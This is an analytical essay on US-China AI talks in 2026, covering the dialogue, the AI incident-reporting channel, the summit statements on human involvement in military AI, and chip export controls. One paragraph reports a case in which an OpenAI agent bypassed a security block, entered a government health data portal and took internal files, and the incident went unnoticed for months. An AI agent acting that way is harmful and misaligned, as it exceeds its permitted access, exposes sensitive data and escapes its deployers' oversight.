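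### The United States and China: from Beijing to Washington

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, were already discussing the technology before 2026. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, recounts the talks in its report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A 'Turning Point' for US and Chinese AI?"). The two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI after a summit in San Francisco in 2023, and held the first session in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

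When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. Formally, this added little to the 2023 agreement. But Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that the two sides had also agreed in principle on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The few available details came in September. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations. They had held a dialogue on AI before, outside that arrangement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, focused on the incident channel in the meetings just before Xi's state visit to Washington.

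Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping Holds Talks with US President Trump") reports that at the White House on September 24, Xi said China and the United States should each develop their strengths rather than guard against each other, and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. According to the Chinese news agency, Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

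Each government then published its own version of the outcome. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
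| The channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The two governments' texts are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. Berkowitz reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump later imposed on his own agencies. China's government wasn't using the term a day later, whether or not it had agreed to. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also refers only to artificial intelligence. Neither government's passage contains the word "safety".

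They don't define an "incident" either. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the Chinese statement "light on details". Rudd understood in early October that the channel was already running. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

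An international alert channel can only pass on what companies report to their own governments, and an incident in Australia shows how that could delay or prevent a warning. CCTV reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data bypassed a security block, entered a government health data portal and obtained internal files. OpenAI did not notice until August and informed Australia on September 10. If the portal had been Chinese, the American government could not have warned China promptly, because OpenAI did not yet know what had happened. Even after August, federal AI policy would not have required OpenAI to tell the American government.

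### Shenzhen: guardrails and soldiers

In a November 10 speech quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan involved no commitment to slow AI development.

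Trump and Xi met on November 19. Trump then told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The report interprets this in one place as the definition of "minimum" and in another as the definition of superintelligence (SI), but the leaders evidently settled neither. On the same day Trump said he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" and would not allow them, so any American guardrails would have to be weak or voluntary.

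The other reported result concerns military AI, which most international texts on AI leave out. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Bessent from a television interview after the trip. He described the agreement in at least three ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved.

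These are different promises. If officers launched an attack and a drone then picked one of the targets by itself, that would break the first version. It might comply with the second, depending on what counts as a major action, and would clearly comply with the third. Even the narrowest version goes further than the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

The word "involved" is just as uncertain. CCTV relays a CNN report that the US military once prepared to board a merchant ship because of a mistaken intelligence report that it carried nuclear material. An analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and an officer discovered this only at the last moment. If the officer had missed the error, the boarding would still have satisfied all three of Bessent's versions, because humans were involved throughout.

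The evidence for both results is American officials' televised accounts of a private conversation. It is weaker than the evidence for the September outcome, which each government put in writing.

The leaders discussed AI, which may count as a session of the dialogue promised for November, depending on how a session is defined. But on November 17 EconoTimes still described the talks as due, and neither BigGo Finance nor AsiaOne mentions a separate meeting of experts, an exchange of testing methods or any progress on the incident channel. The two governments appear to have been more specific about trade. A new trade council held its first meeting on November 13, and officials were working through lists of goods worth about $30 billion on each side for tariff cuts.

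### What they did in the same months

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover chips in data centers abroad, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the military agreement. He believed American laboratories have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Chinese government presumably sees the same policy as an example of what Xi meant when he warned about countries guarding against each other.

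China has been no more willing to hold back. In September it rejected Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down while keeping the American chip restrictions in place. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), another Associated Press report, notes that Amodei had also called for cooperation with China on the pace of development.

That refusal is a poor test of China's intentions. Amodei runs a company and could not make an offer on behalf of the United States, and Trump also opposed a slowdown. A plan that limits both countries but denies one of them the best chips would restrict that country much more. Nobody yet knows how China would respond to an official offer of equal limits, because the United States has not made one.

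### Early cooperation or empty words?

One can read these events as the start of real cooperation. In 2024 Sheehan thought binding agreements were unlikely, but that narrow technical work might be possible if both countries first recognized a common threat. Before the Washington summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the two leaders only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. The leaders have now acknowledged this in writing. If Bessent's account is right, they have also moved beyond nuclear weapons to military operations in general. The chip controls do not rule out this reading, since the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear accidents while competing in almost everything else.

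The lack of follow-up counts against this reading. Washington and Moscow signed the memorandum for their crisis hotline in June 1963 and had the line working by August. Six months after the reported agreement in principle in Beijing, neither government had publicly named an office to run the AI channel or an event that would trigger it. Some of the follow-up may be secret for good reasons, but secrecy does not explain why the president said that the leaders had left the guardrails undefined.

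Alternatively, both leaders may have wanted credit for acting on AI without accepting any limits. This would explain the vague wording, the missing expert session and Trump's promise on the same day to block strong regulation. It also fits Sheehan's account of Bletchley, because China again gained a place in the discussions while giving up little.

A desire for applause explains less well why the leaders chose an incident channel. Leaders who want only applause can issue a statement of principles, which is too vague for anyone to show that they broke it. A channel is easier to check, because after the next serious incident reporters will ask whether anyone used it. Nor does a desire for applause explain why the subject came up at all three summits, or why Bessent gave it so much attention before the second. Xi's call for human control also matches guidelines on AI agents that Chinese regulators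 had issued to domestic companies in May, so it was not meant only for foreign audiences.

The two governments seem to share a real but limited worry, and neither has yet given up much to act on it. An actual alert would be stronger evidence of that worry than another summit, because the government sending it would have to tell its main rival that a model built in its own country had gone wrong, and perhaps reveal what that model can do. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their officials could use the meeting to settle much smaller questions, such as who answers the channel and whether a case like the Australian one would warrant an alert.
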